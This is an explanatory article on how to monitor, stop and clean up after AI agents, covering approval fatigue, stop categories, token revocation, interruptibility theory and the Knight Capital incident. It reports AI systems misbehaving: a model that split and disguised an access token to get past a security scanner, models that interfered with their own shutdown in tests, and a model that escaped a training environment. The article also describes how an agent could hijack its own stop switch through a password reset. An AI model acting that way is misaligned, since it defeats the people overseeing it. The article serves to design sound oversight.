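Microsoft puts the running indicator on the Windows taskbar. Petri's *Ignite 2025* describes an icon for each agent task, with status marks and a card that shows progress when the user points at the icon. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* (2026) reports that this taskbar support is optional and off by default, which makes sense for starting agents but less for noticing that they are running. Early testers of Copilot Actions could also see an unintended sign of a running agent. If they tried to shut down during a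 task, Windows could warn them that "Someone else is still using this PC." Microsoft lists this warning as a known issue, though it was roughly accurate because the agent has its own user account.

A scheduled agent is idle most of the time, so an icon that appears only while it is working isn't enough to keep it in view. OpenClaw puts a clock badge on conversations that have an active job, and its list of jobs shows when each will run next.

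Showing what an agent is doing is harder than starting it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that tried to use an access token to get at other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the token, the model split it into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while the program was running. According to OpenAI, each step can look acceptable on its own even when nobody would approve the whole sequence. The company paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the entire run. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

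Ines can do a simple version of this herself if the display puts her request next to a summary of the work so far. If she asked for a train and the summary lists four fare searches and then 30 files from her contracts folder, she can see that something is wrong without any technical knowledge.

An agent that shows its next step before taking it gives the user time to object. For example, it could hold a message to a client for ten minutes, then send it unless she stops it. This doesn't work for a payment to a stranger, because she might be asleep and unable to object.

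### How often people step in

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, which cover Claude Code before the change of default. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

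This is plausible, but the figures don't show whether users interrupted the right turns. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 per cent of interruptions), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Preventing a dangerous act isn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists, which account for 68 per cent of interruptions. Users often have little time to step in, since half of all turns end within about 45 seconds. But about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

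People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a human played some part in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent for complex ones. Claude made these classifications without access to any later human checks. In Claude Code, the agent paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are useful when the model is uncertain, but Ines can't count on a hijacked assistant to pause.

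Most Claude Code users are programmers, who can at least read the commands. But evidence from aviation suggests that even trained people often fail to intervene when they should. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and "go around" if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, even though they have instruments, clear rules and full authority to act. Since most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, experience makes the rule seem too cautious. Ines would have a similar experience if her assistant's first hundred odd-looking requests all turned out to be fine.

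In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the supervising the policies expect of them. Green also warned that a rule requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. Most of this evidence concerns officials who receive a score or a recommendation, so it doesn't apply directly to someone watching her own agent.

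A visible stop button doesn't guarantee that anyone will press it. *The Law of Stop* recounts that in February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than 20 minutes people walked past without pressing the marked button, and he later died. The paper also cites research in which bystanders stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts, so this case is unusual. Still, a man trapped on an escalator is much easier to notice than a bad line in an agent's log.

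### Asking often or asking well

The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask before every action, which lets the user catch any mistake if she reads every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of requests, and the figure was 97 per cent by the August announcement. A high approval rate is not alarming in itself, because most requests are harmless.

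Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous approval request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is known as approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83 per cent of testers didn't refuse the command even early on.

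These rates remove nearly all the benefit of asking in the ticket example, where buying at once was worth 5 and waiting for Ines was worth 9 if she made no mistakes. If she wrongly rejects 3 per cent of good tickets and approves 86.4 per cent of bad ones, waiting is worth 9 − 9 × 0.03 − 4 × 0.864, or about 5.27. If she approves 95 per cent of bad ones, as the tired testers did, waiting is worth 4.93, and the assistant would do better to buy at once.

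Real users may be more careful than the testers, whose own files were not at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer runs with fewer interruptions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant requests don't keep people safe but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security results.

There is better evidence that frequent permission requests lead people to switch them off. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If an agent is designed to ask permission for every action, its users may turn the requests off entirely.

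An agent can instead ask rarely and make each request worth reading. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them, compared with 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action. Many of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. A plan is also easier to judge than a single command. Ines can tell whether "book the 9:04 to Lyon, €94, non-refundable, then email the client" is what she wants, but she may not know what a particular command does.

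Anthropic uses a second model to decide which actions to ask about. In the study, this model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The model did less well in an earlier test, where it let through 17 per cent of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in actual use, while blocking only 0.4 per cent of ordinary ones. Anthropic admitted that the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

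Fixed rules can handle much of this for a personal assistant. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of its customers' tool calls were irreversible. If Ines's assistant makes 250 calls a day and asks only about the irreversible ones, she gets two requests. Her number would be higher, because nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software work, while her assistant sends emails and spends money. But she would still have time to read even ten requests a day.

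The rules could require her approval for any non-refundable purchase, any payment to someone new and any file sent outside her business. Some of these requests would be unnecessary, but the rules don't rely on a model to work out what she has already agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

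## Building a stop that works

Some bad actions will get past the rules, the automatic checks and Ines herself, and then she has to stop the assistant while it is working. Factories faced this problem long before software companies did, and their standards are a useful starting point because they define what pressing a stop button should do, which the term "kill switch" does not specify.

### Cutting, finishing or holding

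*The Law of Stop* quotes ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, which says the stop must be "initiated by a single human action" and "shall override all other functions". For an agent, this means one press with no confirmation prompt, and nothing the model is doing may delay it. A stop that depends on typing the right phrase, as OpenClaw's did for Summer Yue, doesn't meet these requirements.

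IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

For a software agent, the nearest equivalent to a motor's power is the ability to act, which comes from a running program with access to tools.

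| Category | What happens to the agent | If Ines stops it while it is paying for a ticket | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: cut at once | The program ends and loses its access immediately | The payment may go through without the program saving the booking reference | It can leave a step half done |
| 1: finish, then cut | The program completes the current step within a time limit, then loses its access | The program saves the reference and ends | One more action takes place |
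| 2: hold with power on | The program starts no new step but stays logged in | The program saves the reference and waits for her | A hijacked agent keeps its access |

On a machine, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power can start moving again. The same rule makes sense for agents. A category 2 stop, which leaves the assistant logged in to Ines's accounts, works well when she wants to pause it and check a date with her client. If she suspects that someone has hijacked the assistant, she should use a stop that also logs it out.

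The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on whether the current step is the problem. If the assistant is deleting her mail, Ines wants to cut it off mid-step. If it is saving her accounts to a file, a sudden cut could leave a file she can't open. Category 1 works only if steps are short. "Delete everything older than 15 February" could run for minutes as a single step, so the mail tool should delete in small batches, and the program should switch to category 0 if a step hasn't finished after, say, ten seconds.

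Other machines show why an abrupt stop isn't always the safest. *The Law of Stop* explains that escalators have a "glide stop" for ordinary use, which slows the steps gradually so that riders don't pitch forward, while the emergency stop acts immediately and can injure people. In a chemical plant, a sudden halt can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order.

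The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", but it doesn't define a safe state, so whoever builds the agent has to. For Ines's assistant, a reasonable definition is that no program can still act through her accounts, no file is half written, and there is a record of every outgoing request that hasn't been answered.

### Six places to stop an agent

*The Law of Stop* lists six places where someone can halt an agent. Halting it at any one of them leaves something running or unfinished.

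| Where the halt takes place | What it achieves | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no more output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The agent program, which may try again or use another tool | Deployer |
| The server that runs the agent program | That copy of the program ends | The model, and the chance to start the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
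| The servers that run the model | The model answers no more requests | The agent program and the tool calls it has already made | Model provider |
| The processors in those servers | The model has nothing to run on | Processors already in use, since export controls cover buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment goes off | Effects on other systems, and possibly damaged logs | Utility or data centre |

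None of these halts recalls an email or refunds a payment, so cleaning up is a separate job.

The best place for Ines's main stop is at the interfaces to her assistant's tools, because nearly everything the assistant does passes through them. But she has to close all of them. If she cuts off only the mailbox tool, an assistant that also has a web browser might open her mail there. The deployer can prevent this by sending every tool request through a single gateway, a small program that either passes the request on or refuses it. Tools that the provider runs on its own servers, such as Anthropic's web search, bypass the gateway, so the deployer has to leave them out or find another way to stop them.

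If the assistant runs on Ines's own laptop, ending the agent program may not stop it for long. Many background programs run under a supervisor, software that restarts them when they crash. Unless the stop also switches off the supervisor, the assistant may be running again within seconds.

Stopping the model can take longer than the user expects. Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support site, explained that cancelling a background job on the company's Azure OpenAI service is only "best effort", so a job that has already started may still finish. The agent program should discard any answer that arrives after a stop, because it could contain another request to pay someone.

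The processors and the power supply matter less to Ines. Cutting power to a data centre would interrupt thousands of other people's work, and unplugging her laptop has no effect while the battery lasts.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents set up their own message board using a shared store of software components that OpenAI had intended them only to read. *The Law of Stop* treats that channel as another place to intervene. Closing it could stop agents from passing each other instructions even before anyone has found all the agents.

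### The order of a stop

None of the laws or bills that *The Law of Stop* surveys specifies the order of the steps in a stop. The following order makes it hard for an agent to undo one step before the next is complete.

1. **Block new actions.** The gateway refuses every new request from the assistant and from anything the assistant has started. This takes a fraction of a second, and Ines can easily reverse it after a false alarm.
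2. **Revoke the credentials.** The program loses its logins to her mail, files and payment service, in case a request finds a way round the gateway.
3. **End sub-agents and queued jobs.** A sub-agent is another agent that the assistant has started to handle part of a task.
4. **Preserve the logs.** The stop routine saves the current prompt, the latest tool results and the list of unanswered requests. Only then does it end the main program.

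Blocking comes first because the other steps take time. If Ines ended a sub-agent while the assistant could still act, the assistant could start another.

The stop routine needs a complete list of sub-agents to end them all. The agent program can record each one as it starts, but a sub-agent might start others that aren't on the list. It is safer to run the whole group in one container, a closed-off part of the computer that the operating system can shut down in a single operation. Sub-agents on other companies' computers are harder to stop. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management for systems of several agents as still an area of research.

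The logs come last because ending a program erases whatever it held only in memory. The program should still write its log as it goes, to a place where the assistant can't change or delete earlier entries, so that only the most recent details remain to be saved. If the gateway may have failed, Ines should end the program first and accept the loss of some records.

### Why a revoked login can keep working

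When Ines connects the assistant to her mailbox, the mail service gives the agent program an access token, a string of characters that works as a temporary key. Many services check only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired, not whether the user has since withdrawn her permission. If Ines revokes the login, the program can't get a new token, but the one it already has may still work.

Suppose tokens last 60 minutes and the program received one just before she revoked the login. The token may still work for 60 minutes, enough for 720 rounds at five seconds each. If she revokes the login at a random moment, the token will have an average of 30 minutes left.

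With tokens that last five minutes, the longest delay falls to 60 rounds, but the program has to renew its token 12 times an hour instead of once. A service can also check every request against a current list of revoked tokens, which ends access almost immediately but adds a lookup each time.

The gateway protects Ines during this gap only if nobody has copied the token, because an attacker can use a copy from another computer without going through her gateway. The gateway should therefore hold the tokens and attach them to requests itself, so that neither the model nor any code it runs ever has access to them. The stop screen should also show when access will end, such as "Mail access ends by 15:42" instead of "Stopped", to help her decide whether to call the mail provider.

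### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

According to *The Law of Stop*, some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, even when told to allow it, though the tests were artificial and don't show how common this behaviour is. An agent can also ignore a typed request to stop for a more ordinary reason, which is that the request is one of several instructions in the prompt and the agent may follow another. OpenAI describes a similar conflict, in which users told a model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it posted them on the software site GitHub, as the instructions for its benchmark called for.

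*The Law of Stop* concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. Putting a button in a separate window isn't enough. If the assistant can run code under Ines's account on her laptop, it can change any file she can, including the one that stores the switch's position. The switch needs at least its own account, and preferably its own computer or online service. The agent should be able to read the switch but not write to it.

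An agent may also be able to reach the switch indirectly. Suppose Ines controls the switch through a website and can reset her password by email. An assistant that reads her mail could use the reset link to take over the switch. She should register that account with a separate email address whose inbox the assistant can't open.

Outsiders may also target the switch. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Attackers had designed it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. *The Law of Stop* recounts that people discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. If an attacker disables a switch without causing such an accident, people may not notice until they need the switch.

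Ines should therefore also be able to stop the assistant without relying on the same software. Many banks let customers freeze a card in their app, which blocks new card payments whatever state the assistant is in. Mail providers often have a page where she can disconnect outside programs. These controls are slower than a single button, and she may have to use several of them, but the assistant's deployer can't break them by accident.

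### When the agent loses contact with the switch

An agent that runs until it receives a stop signal will keep running if its connection breaks, and an attacker can prevent a stop by blocking the signal.

The alternative is to let the assistant run only while it keeps receiving permission. Automatic shutdown systems in process plants commonly work this way, moving the plant towards a safe state when they lose power or a signal. *The Law of Stop* notes that this is industry practice, not a requirement of the main standard.

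For Ines's assistant, the switch could issue permissions that last 30 seconds and renew them every 10 seconds. If the renewals stop, whether because the switch has crashed or someone has cut the connection, the gateway closes within 30 seconds. With one-second permissions, the assistant would stop sooner, but any brief network fault would interrupt its work.

Renewing the permission depends on the connection between the gateway and the switch, not the one to Ines's phone. When her train enters a tunnel, the switch can keep renewing the permission and the assistant can keep sorting her files. But she can't press the button until the train comes out, so the assistant should hold any action she would need to stop quickly, such as a large payment.

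The drawback of this design is that anyone who can break the connection can stop the agent. For an assistant with a payment card, an unnecessary halt will usually do less harm than being unable to stop the agent. Where people depend on the agent, as with the housing association's repair requests, the deployer needs another way to provide the service during a halt.

Some researchers want to build the same principle into the processors that run AI models. A chip would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation. *The Law of Stop* observes that such a system would be only as good as the renewal decisions and the evidence behind them.

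### Agents with no reason to resist a stop

Researchers have also tried to design agents that accept being stopped. One of the best-known proposals is Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to prefer the actions that earn more. As *The Law of Stop* summarises the problem, a program that people repeatedly interrupt can learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

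Suppose a simple learning assistant can either sort invoices, which earns 6 points, or clear out newsletters, which earns 10. To clear newsletters, it opens the folder for no points and then deletes them. Half the time Ines interrupts it once the folder is open, and it earns nothing. Two standard methods give different values for opening the folder:

- Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually follows. Half the time this is 10 and half the time it is 0, so the average is 5.
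- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, even if the program doesn't get to take it. Deleting the newsletters is worth 10, so opening the folder is also worth 10.

The Sarsa program will learn to sort invoices, because Ines keeps interrupting the other job. If it found an action that disabled her button, it could learn that taking that action raises the value of opening the folder from 5 to 10. The Q-learning program would gain nothing by disabling the button, because it estimates that value at 10 either way.

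Orseau and Armstrong call a program safely interruptible if interruptions don't affect what it eventually learns to do. They showed that Q-learning has this property and that a modified version of Sarsa can have it too, as long as the interruptions leave the program enough opportunities to learn.

This doesn't solve the problem for a language-model assistant. The model usually doesn't learn new values each time Ines stops it. It may also be able to infer from the prompt that a stop would leave its task unfinished, even if nobody has ever stopped it. A program that has no reason to disable the button also has no reason to keep it working.

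Elliott Thornley (2025) proved that agents that meet a few seemingly modest conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or sometimes try to get it pressed. Some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can make this worse.

A large penalty for disobedience doesn't ensure that an agent will obey a stop. If the agent loses 1,000 points for ignoring a stop, a task worth 1,001 points is enough to justify ignoring it. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues (2025) proved that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. They propose that the agent first discard every option that disobeys a stop, then compare the rest by usefulness.

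Vincent Conitzer (2026) suggests giving an agent the main goal of being switched off. A weak agent can't achieve this, so it does useful work instead. An agent that became able to escape its confinement would use that ability to shut itself down. But as Conitzer recognises, this helps only if developers then stop building stronger systems.

These ideas may eventually make agents easier to stop, but none removes the need for an outside switch. Even Benavoli's method works only if the systems around the agent can bring it to a safe state.

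### Slowing, isolating and ending an agent

A monitor that can only shut the agent down will either act too rarely or interrupt too much harmless work. Anthropic's automatic check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, so if Ines's assistant makes 250 tool calls a day, a similar monitor would produce about one false alarm a day. She might soon switch the monitor off if each false alarm ended the task, but a short delay would annoy her much less.

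The response can instead depend on how serious the problem looks:

- **Slow down.** The gateway allows fewer actions per minute.
- **Hold.** The assistant waits until Ines has looked at what it is doing.
- **Isolate.** The assistant keeps running but loses its network connection and any tools that could change something, so that someone can examine it.
- **End.** The full stop sequence runs.

Slowing an agent down can give its user time to act. *The Law of Stop* cites *SafetyDrift* (2026), in which Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori tested a monitor for agents that gradually go beyond their task. The monitor caught 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At five seconds a step, Ines would have about 18 seconds to respond. If the gateway slowed the assistant to one step a minute after the warning, she would have almost four minutes.

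OpenAI has used both holding and isolation. Its monitor for long-running models can hold a session, and even with the monitor in place, OpenAI restored only limited access to the model that had led it to build the monitor. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached what OpenAI classes as the most serious level of hacking ability. According to *The Law of Stop*, OpenAI continued developing Astra but paused internal uses that lacked stronger security and moved the model to isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access.

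The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, includes a similar range of options. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system.

The steps don't always have to come in order. If an attacker may have copied Ines's credentials, the program should revoke access immediately, because slowing the assistant wouldn't stop the attacker from using the copies.

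### Control Room and CrowdStrike's switch

By early November 2026, OpenAI had built a central stop for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job that uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or end the job.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops a training job. Monitoring models watch the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and they raise an alert or pause the job depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds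 because the system stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until it is working again. OpenAI applies this protection to all research on its most advanced models and is extending it to other research.

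Control Room is a good example of a switch outside the agent's reach, but it works by withholding the model's output. If the model has already started a program that deletes files, that program could finish without the model. Control Room also doesn't cover the services that OpenAI sells to customers, so Ines couldn't use it to stop her assistant even if the assistant ran on an OpenAI model. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says those services have a more centralised design and their own emergency procedures.

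The security company CrowdStrike launched its "AI Kill Switch" on 4 November. Fadilpašić (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, reported that it is part of a product called Falcon Guardian. CrowdStrike (2026) describes it more modestly, as quick control over access to AI models and a "foundation" for coordinated containment of agents. Cutting off access to a model stops agents that depend on it from making new decisions, but doesn't by itself end the agent programs, cancel requests they have already sent or revoke their logins. A business buying such a switch should ask which of these it also does.

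### How much happens before the stop takes effect

Suppose Ines's assistant starts deleting the wrong emails at five a second. She takes 20 seconds to notice and 15 to reach the control, and the stop takes another five seconds to work. By then 40 seconds have passed and the assistant has deleted 200 emails.

The calculation makes it possible to compare improvements:

| Change | Messages deleted |
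|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| The stop works instantly | 175 |
| The control is already in her hand | 125 |
| The assistant can delete only one message a second | 40 |
| The assistant needs her confirmation after 50 deletions | 50 |

A faster switch helps little here, because most of the delay comes before she presses it. If the stop took 35 seconds, the longest delay in Control Room, the assistant would delete 350 messages.

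The speed limit looks best in the table only because Ines notices the problem within 20 seconds. If she were away for 15 minutes, an assistant limited to one deletion a second would remove 900 messages before she saw it. The limit of 50 deletions would still hold the loss to 50 messages, and the assistant would reach it after ten seconds, before she noticed anything.

In practice, delays can be much longer, even at companies that expect trouble. On 20 September 2026, a model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. At five seconds a round, Ines's assistant could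 complete 1,800 rounds in that time. An alert should therefore keep sounding, even after someone has acknowledged it, until the program has confirmed that the agent has stopped.

To limit deletions, the mail tool should count messages rather than requests, because one request could delete 500 messages. The limit should cover the assistant and all its sub-agents together, since ten sub-agents with separate limits of 50 could still delete 500. The count shouldn't reset when the program restarts, a new conversation opens or a new day begins. If it reset daily, an assistant that deleted 49 messages a day could remove 1,470 in 30 days without asking. The count should reset only when Ines confirms, after seeing a list of what the assistant has deleted.

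## Cleaning up after a stop and deciding when to restart

Stopping a software agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose Ines stops her assistant at 15:40, while it is arranging a two-day trip to a client in Marseille. By then it has bought a train ticket, emailed the client an arrival time, sent a booking request to a hotel that hasn't replied, and moved 30 of the 50 files in a project folder to a new location.

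Some of what an agent leaves behind also keeps working after the agent stops. The assistant may have set up a rule that forwards invoices to a bookkeeper, shared a folder through a public link, or started a free trial that becomes a paid subscription after 14 days. These are easy to miss because they don't look unfinished. The program's log should therefore list every setting the assistant changed, as well as its messages and payments.

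Ines doesn't know whether the hotel request went through, so if she sends it again, she may end up with two rooms. Many payment services let a program attach a reference number to each request and treat a second request with the same number as a repeat, so the customer pays only once. If a service doesn't offer this, she has to find out whether the first request went through before she tries again.

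### What Ines can undo, and until when

| Type of action | Examples | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Archiving an email, moving a file, adding an entry to her own calendar | A record of how things were before |
| Reversible for a time | Trashing an email, booking a room with free cancellation, queuing a message that hasn't left yet | Acting before the deadline |
| Irreversible | Telling a client something the client has now read, sending a contract to a stranger, completing a cryptocurrency transfer | She can only limit the harm |

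Whether an action can be reversed often depends on what someone prepared beforehand. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if there is a backup.

What to clean up first depends largely on the deadline for undoing each action. Suppose that at 15:40 a message to the client is due to go out in five minutes, free cancellation of a €180 hotel room ends at 18:00, and a deleted email will stay in the trash for 30 days. Ines should deal with the message first, even if paying for the room would be worse for her, because she has more than two hours to cancel it. If tools report an undo deadline for each action, the stop screen can sort the actions by deadline.

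### Preparing to undo

*The Law of Stop* proposes that the law should limit what an agent can make irreversible before a stop takes effect. One of its examples is an agent that sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent can't undo a completed sale, but a waiting period before the sale becomes final would leave time to step in.

Delayed sending does this for email. Suppose a hijacked assistant writes a message every five seconds and the program holds each one for ten minutes. If Ines stops the assistant after eight minutes, 96 messages are waiting and none have been sent. If she takes 15 minutes, 60 have been sent and 120 are waiting. This works only if the stop also freezes the queue. Messages that the assistant has already handed to the mail provider for scheduled sending would still go out on time.

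The drawback is that every legitimate message is ten minutes late. *The Law of Stop* proposes using such delays only for actions that could do enough harm to justify them, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

The mail tool can let the assistant move messages to the trash but not delete them permanently or empty the trash. This protects Ines well against a sudden disaster, but less so against a slow one. If the assistant wrongly trashes one invoice a week and she finds out when she does her taxes at the end of the year, a trash folder that keeps messages for 30 days will hold only the last four or five of the 52.

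A snapshot, a saved copy of a folder as it was at a given moment, lasts as long as Ines keeps it. The program can take one before each task. But if the assistant then changes 40 files and Ines edits three others, restoring the whole folder would erase her edits too. The program should instead restore only the files the assistant changed, and ask Ines about any that she changed as well. The snapshots must be stored where the assistant can't alter them, and someone should test that restoring them works. *The Law of Stop* goes further and suggests that people should be entitled to a "vault", a store of their critical medical and financial records that no agent can access.

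Snapshots can't undo anything that has left Ines's own systems. For that she needs a compensating action, a new act that offsets the earlier one, such as cancelling a booking, asking for a refund or sending a correction. This rarely restores everything. The railway may keep a €15 fee, and the client will have read two messages instead of one. When the program makes a booking, it should save the details needed to cancel it, such as the booking reference and the cancellation terms. Ines or a simple program should carry out the clean-up, not the stopped assistant, because whatever made the assistant go wrong may still be there.

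Finally, the program can label every action with the task it belongs to, so that Ines can undo the whole Marseille trip at once. If she cancels only the ticket, the client will still expect her at the station. A grouped undo should normally work backwards from the latest step. If the assistant renamed a folder and then moved files into it, undoing the rename first would leave the log pointing to a folder name that no longer exists.

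### A stopped state that stays safe

Ines's assistant has to stop in a state that is safe and will stay safe while nobody is looking after it.

*The Law of Stop* gives an example of a stop that did not leave the system safe. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. Just before 1 am the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train once it has stopped.

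After stopping a software agent, its user needs to know what relied on it running. Ines's assistant may have been due to pay an electricity bill on Friday, or to cancel one of two hotel rooms it had reserved while she decided between them. Clients may still be getting automatic replies that promise an answer within the hour. A practical test is whether she could leave everything alone for a week without new harm. To help her pass it, the stop screen should list the jobs the assistant will no longer do and anything it set up that will still run on its own.

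### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading illustrates how much is left to clean up after a stop. Trading programs act very fast, regulators require firms to be able to stop them, and every completed trade involves another party who may want it to stand.

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes what happened to it on 1 August 2012. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

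Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the eight SMARS servers to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag, an on/off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician didn't install the new code on one server, and nobody checked the work.

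On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept trading. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades (roughly 1,500 a second) in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares.

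Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders kept arriving with the flag switched on, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. The repair failed because the earlier version contained the fault, though returning to an earlier version is often sensible. If they had disconnected SMARS from the market first, the same mistake would have cost them nothing. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

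Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares then piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would block further orders. The main monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already.

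When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it hadn't meant to buy. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. But no stop could have removed the positions Knight already held. The SEC (2013) announced that the company would also pay $12 million to settle the charges.

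### What trading rules let a firm cancel

The EU has since required trading firms to have "kill functionality". Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Unexecuted orders are offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. Cancelling them does not undo trades already made. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel the faulty ones and leave the rest.

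ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may combine several switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. This would also be a reasonable standard for Ines. She may need separate switches for her mail, files and card, but she should have to make only one decision.

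Article 14 of the European Commission regulation requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions, and how they will shut a system down without disrupting the market. Article 17 requires them to check their own trading logs against the records of trading venues and brokers. Ines should likewise check her program's log against her bank statement and sent mail, because a program that has gone wrong may also have kept a poor log.

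Sometimes a completed trade can be undone, but the trader doesn't get to decide. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) provides for trading venues to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for example when the member is technically unable to do so. It also provides for venues to cancel completed transactions if their own trading or volatility controls malfunction, a condition that a bug in a trader's software, like Knight's, does not meet.

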